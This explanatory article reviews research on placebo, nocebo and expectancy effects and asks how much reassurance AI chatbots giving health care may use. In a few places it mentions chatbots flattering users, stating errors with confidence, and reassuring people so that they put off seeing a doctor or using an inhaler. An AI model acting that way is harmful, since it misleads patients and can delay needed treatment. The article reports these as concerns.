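# Expectancy and placebo effects when care is delivered by an AI

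## What a placebo effect is, and what counts as care from an AI

A placebo is a treatment without an active ingredient, such as a sugar pill or an injection of salt water. People who receive one often feel better afterwards, partly because they expect to and partly because someone they trust has attended to them. Expectation and attention also add to the benefit of effective treatments, since a patient who takes a real painkiller usually knows what it is and has often been given it by a doctor or nurse. Medical ethicists have long argued over how far clinicians may make use of these effects. The argument now extends to chatbots, because many people take their symptoms and worries to them and get answers within seconds, mostly in a warm, confident tone.

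### Placebo response and placebo effect

The *placebo response* is all the improvement that people show after receiving a placebo, including any recovery that would have happened anyway. The *placebo effect* is the part of that improvement that the placebo and its setting caused. Even clinicians tend to use the two terms interchangeably, which makes placebos look stronger than they are. *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect* (Benedetti, 2025) explains that to isolate the placebo effect, researchers also need a group that receives no treatment at all.

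Suppose researchers give sugar pills to some people with depression and nothing to others, and score everyone's symptoms on a questionnaire. After two months, the people on sugar pills have improved by 8 points on average, and the people who received nothing have improved by 5. The placebo response is 8 points, but the placebo effect is 8 − 5 = 3 points, so crediting the pill with the full 8 would overstate its effect nearly threefold.

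One cause of the untreated group's 5 points is natural recovery. Colds, headaches and bouts of back pain usually end by themselves, and the symptoms of most chronic illnesses rise and fall. Another cause is regression to the mean, a statistical effect that arises because people tend to seek help when their symptoms are worse than usual. Someone whose symptom score varies between 10 and 20 and averages 15 is most likely to see a doctor, or qualify for a trial, in a week when the score is 19. A few weeks later it will probably be nearer 15, even without treatment. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, an analysis of trials with treated, placebo and untreated groups, therefore counts regression to the mean as a form of spontaneous improvement. According to *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?*, some researchers think regression to the mean accounts for most of the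 improvement that people wrongly credit to the placebo effect.

Subtracting 5 from 8 is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with. A randomized trial deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. With enough people, the groups then differ on average only in what they receive, so a gap between them at the end is good evidence that the treatment caused it.

Trials of psychological treatments often use a waitlist control, in which the comparison group carries on as before and gets the treatment later. This controls for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but not for expectancy, which is a person's belief about how much a treatment will help or harm them. People on a waitlist know that their treatment has not started, so if a therapy program beats a waitlist, some of the difference may be a placebo effect.

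Trials measure symptoms on different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the standardized mean difference (SMD). They divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the depression example were 10 points, the placebo effect would have an SMD of 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Researchers usually call an SMD of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

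Few drug trials allow this subtraction because, as Benedetti points out, virtually all of them lack an untreated group. Doctors and drug companies mainly want to know whether the drug beats the placebo. Kirsch describes one attempt to get round this for antidepressants in *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*. In 1998, he and Guy Sapirstein found that placebo groups showed 75% of the improvement that drug groups did, and untreated groups 25%. By this calculation, the placebo effect was 50% of the drug response, twice as much as the drug itself added. But the untreated groups came from psychotherapy studies, not the drug trials, so patients weren't randomly assigned to go untreated, and the two sets of patients may have differed in other ways. The 50% figure is best read as a rough estimate.

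### Nocebo effects and hidden treatment

Expecting harm can also make symptoms worse or produce side effects, which is called a *nocebo effect*. Benedetti describes a comparison of trials of three classes of migraine drug. Patients on placebo reported many side effects, and these matched the side effects of the drug being tested in their trial. Loss of appetite and memory trouble, which are typical of anticonvulsants, appeared among placebo patients only in the anticonvulsant trials. Researchers know less about nocebo effects than about placebo effects, mainly because studying them means making people expect something bad.

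Expectation can matter even when nobody receives a placebo. In an *open-hidden comparison*, every patient gets the same real drug, but only some know they are getting it. Knezevic, Sic and colleagues (2025), in *Justice for Placebo*, review an experiment with 42 patients recovering from chest surgery. All received identical infusions of morphine, but the staff told only one group. An hour later, the informed patients reported less pain. The researchers then stopped the morphine, again telling only one group. Pain rose more steeply among the patients who knew, and by the tenth hour 14 of them had asked for more morphine, compared with six of those who did not know. In the same study, 30 anxious patients received a benzodiazepine, a common sedative. Anxiety fell in the patients who knew about the drug and did not change in those who did not.

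Colloca and colleagues (2004), in *Overt versus covert treatment for pain, anxiety, and Parkinson's disease*, treat the placebo component of a real treatment as the difference between its effect when given openly and its effect when given without the patient's knowledge. On this view, the placebo effect is part of ordinary medicine and is present whenever patients know they are being treated.

In *Revisiting the SSRI vs. placebo debate in the treatment of social anxiety*, Furmark and colleagues discuss a more recent experiment that changed what patients believed about a drug without hiding that they were taking something. Forty-six people with social anxiety disorder took the same dose of the antidepressant escitalopram for nine weeks. A psychiatrist told some of them the truth and told the others that their capsules held an "active placebo" that would only mimic the drug's side effects.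 Half of the correctly informed patients improved to a clinically significant degree, compared with 14% of the misinformed. The trial was small and the patients rated their own symptoms, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, the difference between the groups was a few sentences from a psychiatrist, and a chatbot also delivers care through sentences.

### What counts as care from an AI

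The four kinds of AI care relevant here differ in who the patient thinks is speaking and in whether a clinician takes responsibility for what is said.

Purpose-built therapy chatbots are designed to treat or support people with mental health problems. *Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care* (Hughes, 2026), an article about a Dartmouth psychiatrist, describes one such chatbot, Therabot. It uses generative AI, so it composes its replies instead of picking them from a script. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini were not built for this purpose, but people confide in them anyway.

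AI also writes on behalf of human carers. A program may draft a reply to a patient, or a note that the patient will later read online, for a clinician to edit or approve. *Optimizing the therapeutic potential in clinical settings* (Faria, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a survey in which most of the physicians had used generative AI, chiefly for administrative work. Finally, in online courses for low mood or anxiety, a program may comment on a person's progress through the exercises. Even a simple program can raise expectations with a line such as "your stress is falling".

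Surveys mostly measure chatbot use. KFF, a health policy research organization, polled US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (KFF, 2026). Sixteen percent had used it for mental health, with higher shares among adults aged 18 to 29 (28%) and the uninsured (30%). In KFF's June 2026 poll, 29% of adults reported using AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

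Much of this use is practical. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that a quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A reassuring answer can keep someone from going. Fewer people use chatbots for comfort. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of US adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support.

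Younger people show a similar pattern. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About as many, 19.8%, had received professional counseling. Nearly two-thirds of those who had turned to a chatbot had told nobody they had done so.

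These percentages depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI use it for this purpose, as do almost half of those in severe distress. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that just under 3% of adolescents in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Some of the difference between that figure and RAND's 19.2% may be due to wording, since far more teenagers will recall asking for advice when stressed than will say they sought mental health support. None of these surveys counts patients who have read an AI-drafted message from their doctor, some of whom would not know they had.

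In the RAND survey, 92% of users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. The problem in the depression example also applies here. People tend to open a chatbot on a bad night, and many would have felt better by the next afternoon without it. A satisfaction survey has no untreated group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the chatbot.

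### Placebo effects from software

The idea that software might produce placebo effects is older than today's chatbots. In *The digital placebo effect*, Torous and Firth (2016) observed that mental health apps were multiplying with little clinical data behind them, and that researchers had overlooked the possible contribution of placebo effects. They used "digital placebo effect" to mean placebo-like effects from mobile health tools such as smartphone apps. A *digital placebo* is a program used in research that resembles a digital treatment but has its supposed active part removed or weakened.

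*Induction of Efficacy Expectancies* (Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues, 2021) tested a placebo delivered by smartphone. For 20 days, 132 healthy students in Basel watched two-minute videos that alternated between a plain green picture and a "sound" described as too soft for human ears. The researchers told one group beforehand that such green light and tones act on brain regions involved in unpleasant emotion. A second group took self-portraits and received feedback, supposedly based on the photos, that their mood and stress had improved. The researchers had written this feedback in advance, and it was the same for every student who got it. A third group got both the explanation and the false feedback, and a control group got neither.

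Students' belief in the program still faded over the 20 days. It faded least among those who got both messages and, oddly, among those who got neither. Belief seems to fade faster when students get a promise without signs of progress, or signs of progress without an explanation, than when they get no message. The published results cover what students expected, not how they felt, so they do not show that the app improved anyone's mood. They do suggest that telling people an app will help is not enough to raise their expectations.

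A modern chatbot can show many more signs of competence and care than a green screen could. Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University, discusses this difference in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (2025). Patients form expectations partly from how competent and caring their clinician seems. AI systems write quickly, fluently and confidently, which readers may take as a sign of competence, especially compared with an overworked doctor's hurried, abbreviated notes. The systems also produce many of the signs of empathy. In one blinded experiment that Blease cites, physicians judged ChatGPT's written replies to patients' questions far more empathetic than human ones. If a doctor's confidence and warmth strengthen placebo effects, the same qualities in a program's replies may also strengthen them.

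The same qualities could strengthen nocebo effects. Chatbots make mistakes in an authoritative voice, and Blease suggests that patients who notice or merely fear such errors may become anxious. Some readers find the chatbots' agreeable tone fawning and stop trusting them. More than half of the physicians in the survey that Faria and colleagues summarize agreed that dealing with generative AI could make patients more anxious.

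Blease states that "direct empirical evidence is still lacking." Studies show that readers find AI text empathetic, and other studies show that a clinician's manner can change symptoms, but the argument depends on an AI's apparent empathy changing symptoms too. The closest evidence for this is an experiment that *Triadic relations in healthcare* cites, in which people who were told that a chatbot was designed to be caring rated it as more empathetic, trustworthy and effective, although it behaved no differently. However, these were ratings of the chatbot, and people can rate a carer highly without their symptoms improving.

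Even so, suppose Blease is right, and someone asks a chatbot whether a breathing exercise will stop their panic attacks. The chatbot could answer cautiously that it helps some people. Saying "This will work for you" might bring more relief in the moment, but the chatbot has no grounds to promise that. If reassurance helps, how much of it may an AI use?

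## How expectation changes symptoms, and what it leaves unchanged

How much reassurance an AI may use depends partly on what reassurance can do. A confident forecast is worth more if it reduces pain than if it only changes how people report it, and it is dangerous if it hides a worsening disease. Most experiments on expectation concern pain, because researchers can produce it safely by heating a small patch of skin, and people can rate it within seconds.

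### How people come to expect relief

Verbal suggestion, or telling a patient that a treatment will help, is the most direct way to change what the patient expects. Patients believe it more readily if the speaker seems both warm and competent. But suggestion sometimes has no effect. *Can verbal suggestions strengthen the effects of a relaxation intervention?* found that a short relaxation exercise briefly lowered young adults' anxiety, but adding positive suggestions brought no further benefit.

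People also learn from experience, which psychologists call conditioning. Someone whose headaches have faded after a white tablet a hundred times may get some relief from a white tablet with no drug in it. This may help explain why open-label placebos, which people take knowing they are placebos, sometimes work. In the laboratory, researchers create the experience by switching on a sham device and secretly turning down the heat on the person's arm, so that the device seems to work. Later they apply the same heat with the device on and off, and count any difference in pain as the placebo effect.

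Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, combined suggestion with conditioning in 102 healthy young adults, 17 in a first study and 85 in the main one. Everyone gave a saliva sample for a fake genetic test and wore electrodes for a fake skin test. The supposed pain-relief machine was a defunct stimulator with flashing lights. The experimenters told one group that they would tune the machine to the test results, and turned its dials while the participants watched. They told the control group that the tests only checked whether people could take part, and that the machine worked for pain in general. In the main study, switching it on lowered pain by 5.8 points out of 100 among people who thought it was personalized, and by 1.4 points among the rest.

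The journal's editors noted that the effects were fairly small and the outcomes subjective. The result still matters for chatbots because their answers usually refer to details the user has just typed in, which makes the advice look personalized even if anyone else would get the same advice.

A third route is watching other people improve. Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes*, point out that many digital mental health programs already use it, through testimonials and stories about past patients. Seeing someone benefit, live or on video, has a stronger effect than reading about it, which puts a text-only chatbot at a disadvantage.

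Carers can also pass on an expectation without meaning to. In 2019, psychologists at Dartmouth College published three experiments with 194 students, who worked in pairs, one playing the doctor and the other the patient. The researchers told the doctors that a cream called thermedol dulled heat pain and that another cream did nothing, though both were petroleum jelly. To convince the doctors, the researchers first tried the creams on them and secretly used less heat with thermedol. The doctors then treated their patients with both creams, under instructions not to reveal any difference between them, and the patients received equally strong heat with each.

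In the first experiment, patients rated their pain about 7 points lower out of 100 with thermedol. They also sweated less, as measured by skin conductance, so they probably weren't lowering their ratings just to be polite. The second experiment varied the order of the creams, and the effect appeared only in patients who had tried the dummy cream first. The researchers think healthy people need a painful comparison before a placebo can work on them. In the third experiment, each patient received the creams in the order dummy, thermedol, thermedol, dummy, and the staff running the sessions did not know which was which. The difference shrank to about 4 points.

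It is unclear how the doctors' belief reached the patients. The doctors' faces showed less pain when they applied thermedol, and patients found them more empathetic, but the researchers could not trace the patients' relief to those expressions. A text chatbot has no face and doesn't hold beliefs about a cream the way a student does. Its wording may still convey more or less confidence, but we can't tell from these experiments whether wording alone would be enough.

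### Combining expected pain with sensed pain

One influential account treats felt pain as an estimate. The brain receives signals from the body, which are noisy, and it also has an expectation, built from past experience and from what other people have said. On this account, the brain takes a weighted average of the two, and whichever is more reliable counts for more. The usual measure of reliability is the standard deviation: a small one means a firm expectation or a clear signal. Each weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation squared:

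felt pain = (expectation's weight × expected pain + signal's weight × sensed pain) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Suppose a patient expects pain of 4 out of 10, and the signals from the body correspond to 6. If the two are equally reliable, the patient feels the midpoint, 5. If doubts about the treatment then double the expectation's standard deviation, the expectation's weight falls to a quarter of what it was, and the felt pain becomes (0.25 × 4 + 1 × 6) ÷ 1.25 = 5.6. The expectation now reduces pain by 0.4 points instead of 1.

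The same arithmetic suggests why expectation might matter more for vague symptoms. If the signal's standard deviation doubles instead, the felt pain is 4.4. It also suggests why a bigger promise may not bring more relief. A patient told to expect no pain may not quite believe it. If the expected pain drops to 0 but the expectation's standard deviation is three times the signal's, the felt pain is 5.4, compared with 5 for the modest, believable forecast.

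These numbers are only an illustration, and the "expectation" in the formula may not be something people can report. In an experiment with 104 healthy volunteers, researchers used instructions and conditioning to make a sham electrical treatment seem to ease pain at some settings and worsen it at others. Pain fell by about 4 points out of 100 at the supposedly helpful settings and rose by about 11 at the supposedly harmful ones. Both effects persisted a week later, and the nocebo effect was still larger. Yet the volunteers' stated expectations did not correlate with the size of either effect. What they felt the first time predicted what they felt a week later better than their expectations did.

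Placebos relieve pain partly through endogenous opioids, painkilling chemicals that the brain releases and that act on the same receptors as morphine. In 1978, Levine, Gordon and Fields gave a placebo to patients recovering from dental surgery, followed by naloxone, a drug that blocks those receptors. Naloxone increased pain in the patients the placebo had helped, but not in the others. This is good evidence that placebo pain relief involves more than a change in what people choose to report. Opioids do not explain all of the relief, because later experiments produced placebo pain relief that naloxone did not block.

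### Changing expectations during treatment

Laboratory pain lasts seconds, but patients want relief for months. The nine-week escitalopram trial in social anxiety, described earlier, is closer to that timescale. Furmark and colleagues report that correctly informed patients improved by 2.24 standard deviations, while misinformed patients, who thought their drug was an "active placebo", improved by 1.13. The difference was present by the third week and kept growing.

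Brain scans of 27 of the patients rule out the explanation that the misinformed patients had stopped taking their capsules. Escitalopram works on the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, and the drug occupied the same share of these transporters in both groups, 78% on average. The groups differed in dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and reward. After treatment, the number of available dopamine transporters fell in the informed patients and rose in the misinformed patients, and patients with larger falls tended to have improved more. Furmark and colleagues think this difference reflects extra dopamine release caused by hope of improvement, but it could also be a result of feeling better.

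*Expectancy effects on serotonin and dopamine transporters during SSRI treatment* attributes about half of the improvement to the placebo effect, but the trial doesn't quite establish that. The misinformed patients were told to expect no improvement from their capsules. The trial therefore compared encouragement with discouragement, and because nobody received the drug with a neutral explanation, some of the difference between the groups may be harm done by the discouraging story. A complete design would also include two placebo groups, one told that it was taking the drug and one told the truth. The researchers left these out for ethical and practical reasons.

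Raising expectations can also backfire. In *Optimizing Expectations Leads to Enhanced Efficacy of a Mindfulness-Based Intervention*, Salzmann, Euteneuer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 healthy people, mostly students, to three groups. Two groups did a 23-minute body scan, a mindfulness exercise in which people attend to each part of the body in turn. Beforehand, one of these groups read about the exercise's scientifically proven benefits, and the other read a neutral description. The third group listened to an excerpt from *The Hobbit*.

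Positive mood fell in all three groups, and it fell most among people who had read the praise. Their scores dropped by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.32 after the neutral description and 0.23 after the audiobook. This may be partly because the questionnaire mainly measures excited states such as enthusiasm and would miss people becoming calm. Stress fell by similar amounts in all the groups. But compared with the neutral description, the praise led to a larger drop in stress among people who had expected little from the exercise and a smaller drop among those who had already expected a lot.

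Salzmann and colleagues suggest that the second set of people were disappointed. The trial was a small pilot that made many comparisons without correcting for them, so some of the results may be due to chance. If the pattern holds up, encouragement helps people who expect too little, and a chatbot that is equally enthusiastic with everyone will disappoint some of its most hopeful users.

### Expectation and the outcome of therapy

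In psychotherapy, most of the evidence comes from studies that ask patients at the start how much they expect to improve and then track their outcomes. Schaeuffele and colleagues cite the largest meta-analysis of such studies, which covered 81 samples and 12,722 patients. Patients who expected more improvement did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.18. This means that differences in expectation are associated with about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

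The link between expectation and outcome looks similar in digital treatment. Pontén, Jonsjö and colleagues (2023), in *Association between expectations and clinical outcomes in online v. face-to-face therapy*, pooled individual patient records from trials that compared online and face-to-face therapy. Patients' early ratings of how believable the treatment was and how much they expected from it predicted their outcomes with a coefficient of 0.27, with no detectable difference between formats. Therapists guided the online programs, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot working alone.

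Other online studies have found no clear link. *Does outcome expectancy predict outcomes in online depression prevention?* re-analyzed trmial data and found that expectations did not predict depressive symptoms at the end of the program. Expectations were weakly linked to symptoms at a later follow-up, but the link was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that raising expectations improves outcomes. Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg (2012) point out in *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy* that patients who feel hopeless or have severe symptoms tend to expect less from therapy. Those patients might do worse whatever anyone told them. Some patients may also predict their outcomes well because they know from experience how they respond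 to treatment. Improvement may also raise expectations. Schaeuffele and colleagues note that expectations partway through treatment predict outcomes better than expectations at the start, which would happen if patients who are already improving come to expect more.

When expectation has an effect, it may work by changing what patients do. In one study that Constantino and colleagues review, anxious patients who expected more from cognitive behavioral therapy did more of their homework, and those who did more homework became less anxious. Other studies suggest that expectation may also work through the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. The homework route matters for the ethics of reassurance, since a patient who practices because a chatbot encouraged them gets more of the real treatment, and the benefit does not depend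 on continuing to believe the encouragement.

To settle the question, researchers need to randomly assign which patients have their expectations changed, and few have done so. Constantino and colleagues describe a pilot in which seven depressed patients received cognitive therapy with added work on their expectations and seven received the therapy alone. The first group's depression and hopelessness fell faster early on, but the groups no longer differed by the end of treatment. A larger trial is under way. Its published plan, *Optimizing expectations in an internet- and mobile-based intervention for depression*, describes findings on expectation in online depression treatment as mixed so far. Patients receive either phone calls that work on their expectations, including overly optimistic expectations, or calls that only offer support.

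### The dispute over the size of placebo effects

Many of the experiments above were designed to create strong expectations. Asmus Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche studied the effects of placebos in clinical trials more generally by reviewing trials that had randomly assigned some patients to a placebo and others to no treatment. They published their first review, *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, in 2001. Their 2010 update for Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, drew on 202 trials covering 60 conditions.

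For outcomes measured on a scale, the average placebo effect was small, with a standardized mean difference of 0.23. It was 0.26 when patients rated themselves and 0.13 when an observer rated them. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche concluded that placebos do not have important clinical effects in general, though they can influence what patients report, especially about pain and nausea. They suspected that some of this influence was biased reporting, because patients who receive nothing know it and those who receive a placebo may want to please the people who gave it to them.

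Critics objected to averaging across trials of conditions as different as pain, depression, bacterial infection and marital discord, since few people would expect a sugar pill to cure an infection. In 2005, Wampold and colleagues re-analyzed the trials from the first paper and argued that placebos are powerful in conditions that could plausibly respond to them. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche replied that Wampold and colleagues had found much the same numbers as they had, but interpreted them more enthusiastically.

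A stronger reply is that people in an ordinary drug trial know they may be getting a placebo, while people in experiments on placebo effects often hear that they are getting a powerful painkiller. Vase, Riley and Price compared the two kinds of study in 2002 and found that the average placebo effect on pain was 0.15 standard deviations in ordinary trials and 0.95 in the experiments. What people were told probably accounts for some of this gap, but it may not account for all of it, because the patients were different and much of the experimental pain was brief.

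Placebo effects also varied widely among the pain trials in the Cochrane review. In four German trials of acupuncture, sham needling lowered pain by the equivalent of 16 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale, about three-quarters of what anti-inflammatory drugs achieve for arthritis pain. In three other trials of similar quality, the placebo effect was 3 millimeters, less than the 10 that an expert panel had set as the smallest worthwhile change. Physical placebos such as sham needles tended to have larger effects than placebo pills.

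Despite the titles of their papers, the two sides agree that a placebo given with a noncommittal explanation does little on average, and that a confident explanation or an elaborate procedure can do considerably more, mainly for pain and other self-reported symptoms. A chatbot can supply the confident explanation but not the procedure. The review included nothing resembling a chatbot, so an SMD of 0.23 is reasonable only as a starting guess for a chatbot's placebo effect.

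### Felt breathlessness and lung function

Relief from a symptom doesn't mean that the underlying disease has improved. Wechsler and colleagues showed this in a 2011 trial with 39 asthma patients. At each visit, patients received an inhaler containing albuterol (a drug that opens the airways), a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture, or no treatment, and they went through all four several times in random order. Each time, the researchers asked how much the patients' breathing had improved and measured how much air they could force out in one second.

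| What patients received | Improvement patients reported | Increase in air forced out in one second |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 50% | 20% |
| Placebo inhaler | 45% | about 7% |
| Sham acupuncture | 46% | about 7% |
| No treatment | 21% | about 7% |

Patients reported almost as much improvement after the placebos as after the drug, but their lung measurements improved no more after the placebos than after no treatment. Without the no-treatment visits for comparison, the 7% increase after the placebo inhaler would have looked like a small placebo effect on the lungs.

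Expectation sometimes changes the body too. The students at Dartmouth sweated less, and Meissner, Distel and Mitzdorf's 2007 review of placebo trials found that placebos improved physical measures such as blood pressure more often than biochemical ones such as cholesterol. Expectation seems to have the most influence on processes the brain is directly involved in, such as pain, anxiety and the nervous control of the heart and blood vessels. There is little evidence that it shrinks tumors or kills bacteria.

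The anthropologist Daniel Moerman, in an editorial published alongside the asthma trial, asked whether it might be enough for patients to feel better. It may well be enough for a chronic ache with no dangerous cause. But asthma can kill, and breathlessness prompts people to use their inhaler or go to a hospital. Someone who feels better after a chatbot's reassurance may put off both, even though their airways are as narrow as before.

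## Placebos that work without deception

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers misled people about what they were getting, which doctors cannot ethically do to patients. An *open-label placebo* involves no deception, because the person taking it knows it is a placebo. If people still get some relief, an AI could in principle use expectation while telling the truth.

In 1965, Park and Covi became the first researchers to try placebos without deception, according to *Effects of open-label placebos in clinical trials* (von Wernsdorff, Loef and colleagues, 2021). Their patients knew they were taking sugar pills, and their symptoms still fell. But the study had no untreated group, so it could not isolate a placebo effect. For more than 40 years, few researchers followed it up.

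### The irritable bowel trial

The trial reported in *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) revived the idea. The researchers recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits. They advertised the trial as "a novel mind-body management study", so the volunteers were probably more open to the idea than most patients.

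Each patient met a doctor or a nurse practitioner, who explained that the pills were inert, like sugar pills, and contained no medication. The provider then spent about 15 minutes on four points:

- The placebo effect is powerful.
- The body can respond to placebo pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell.
- A positive attitude helps but is not necessary.
- Taking the pills faithfully is critical.

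Patients learned which group they were in only at the end of the visit. Thirty-seven went home with a bottle labeled "placebo pills" and instructions to take two capsules twice a day for three weeks. The other 43 got no pills, but they had heard the same explanation and their visits were just as long and friendly.

On the main measure, patients rated their change since the start from 1 (substantially worse) to 7 (substantially improved), with 4 meaning no change. After three weeks, the placebo group averaged 5.0 and the untreated group 3.9, an SMD of 0.79. Fifty-nine percent of the placebo group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the untreated group. Quality of life also improved more with the placebo, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

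The 59% is higher than the 30 to 40% that placebo groups usually report in drug trials for this condition. Kaptchuk and colleagues suggest that certainty helps, because their patients knew they were getting the treatment under study, while patients in a drug trial know they may not be. *Deception is not necessary for the placebo effect, finds new study* (Balfour, 2021) describes a later trial in which irritable bowel patients who knowingly took a placebo improved about as much as patients who took one without knowing whether it was the drug.

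### The average effect in 60 trials

By late 2023, researchers had run enough trials for a much broader estimate. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomized trials with 4,648 participants. Most trials used pills, but some used nasal sprays, creams, decaffeinated coffee or sham acupuncture. Half of the trials lasted a week or less.

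| Trials or outcomes | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| People with a diagnosed condition | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Generally healthy people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| Self-reported outcomes | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| With a suggestive explanation | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Without one | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

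The effect was larger in patients than in healthy people, who have less to recover from, and larger for self-reports than for objective physical or behavioral measurements. Chance is unlikely to account for either difference, but it could account for the gap between trials with and without a suggestive explanation, because only eight comparisons lacked one and their results varied a lot.

The confidence interval for all trials shows how precisely we know the average effect, but the effect differs from one setting to another. To show what a clinic might expect, Fendel and colleagues give a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new setting will probably fall. They estimate that true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Two standard deviations on either side of the average of 0.35 gives −0.15 to 0.85, and uncertainty about the average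 widens this slightly, to −0.17 to 0.87. So open-label placebos help on average, but in some settings they may do nothing or make people feel slightly worse.

In trials with patients, the prediction interval was only 0.35 to 0.58 because the estimated variation between trials was zero. This interval may make the effect look more dependable than it is. The estimate of zero is uncertain because it comes from 24 comparisons, most of them small, and it would be surprising if placebos worked equally well for depression, hay fever and back pain.

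Earlier reviews found larger effects. A review of five trials put the SMD at 0.88, and a 2021 review of 11 trials by von Wernsdorff and colleagues put it at 0.72. Both covered only clinical trials, so the fair comparison is with 0.47, not 0.35. Fendel and colleagues suspect that striking results were published before disappointing ones. Weak methods also contributed, since excluding trials at high risk of bias lowered the 2021 review's estimate to 0.49.

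Even the lower figures exceed the SMD of 0.26 that the Cochrane review described earlier found for concealed placebos on self-rated outcomes. It would be strange if telling people they were taking a placebo made it work better. One explanation is that open-label trials include a persuasive speech, which ordinary drug trials lack. The other is that open-label trials overestimate the effect.

### The sceptical reading

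Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche suspected that patients report improvement out of politeness. That concern applies here too, especially since people who get an open-label placebo have just heard that it should help. People who get nothing may also be disappointed and rate their condition as worse. Either tendency would produce a difference on questionnaires but not on physical measurements, which is roughly what the pooled results show.

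One result from the irritable bowel trial fits this reading. On a 500-point questionnaire about specific symptoms, the untreated patients improved by 46 points, close to the 50 that count as a meaningful change. Yet when asked for an overall rating, they reported no change on average. Disappointment may have lowered that rating, so the SMD of 0.53 from the symptom questionnaire is probably a safer estimate than the 0.79 from the overall rating.

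The usual checks for bias cannot resolve this question. Studies score worse on the standard checklist for randomized trials when people who know their treatment rate their own symptoms. Fendel and colleagues relaxed this rule, as earlier reviewers had, because it would have put every trial in the worst category. They still rated only two of the 60 trials as having a low risk of bias.

One reply from defenders of open-label placebos is that when Kaptchuk and colleagues asked the untreated patients whether they had been disappointed, 29 of the 38 who answered said no. This is only mildly reassuring, because patients who exaggerate an improvement out of politeness might also deny being disappointed.

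Trials with a *covert placebo* provide a better reply. In these, the comparison group receives the same spray or pill as the open-label group but is given a technical reason for taking it, unrelated to feeling better. These people have no reason to feel left out, so if disappointment were inflating the results, the effect should be smaller in these trials. Instead, it was 0.50 in the seven trials with covert placebos, compared with 0.29 in trials where the comparison group got nothing. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the disappointment theory. Covert placebos do less to rule out politeness, because the open-label group still knows it is supposed to improve.

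Brain imaging can test more directly whether people report less pain out of politeness. In *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, Ashar, Sun and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people with chronic back pain to usual care alone or usual care plus a single injection of salt water. The injection group watched two videos about placebos and talked with a sympathetic doctor, who then injected the salt water under the skin where the back hurt most. A month later, their pain had fallen by 0.61 points more than the usual-care group's on a scale from 0 to 10, an SMD of 0.45. This is modest, though Ashar and colleagues note that anti-inflammatory drugs and steroid injections do about as well for back pain.

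Before and after treatment, the patients had their brains scanned while lying on a balloon that inflated to make their backs hurt. After the placebo, activity during this pain was lower in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body, and higher in parts of the prefrontal cortex that help regulate pain. One of these prefrontal areas also became more closely linked with a region of the brainstem that can dampen pain signals. Studies of concealed placebos in healthy volunteers have found broadly similar changes. Ashar and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids, partly blocked the relief from an open-label placebo.

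These findings make it unlikely that politeness explains all of the pain relief. They do less to rule out disappointment, because a nocebo effect among discouraged people in the usual-care group could produce the same difference between the two groups' scans. Half of the people in that group had enrolled in a parallel trial of a psychological treatment and been assigned not to get it. The scans also showed no differences in three of the six brain regions the researchers had chosen to examine.

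A year later, the difference in pain was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but over the whole year the placebo group reported less depression, anger, anxiety and disturbed sleep. Those benefits were not apparent after the first month, and it is hard to see why one injection of salt water would improve mood only later. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Whether the script is accurate

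People given an open-label placebo know that it is a placebo, but they can still be misled about what it will do. Most trials have used some version of the four points from 2010.

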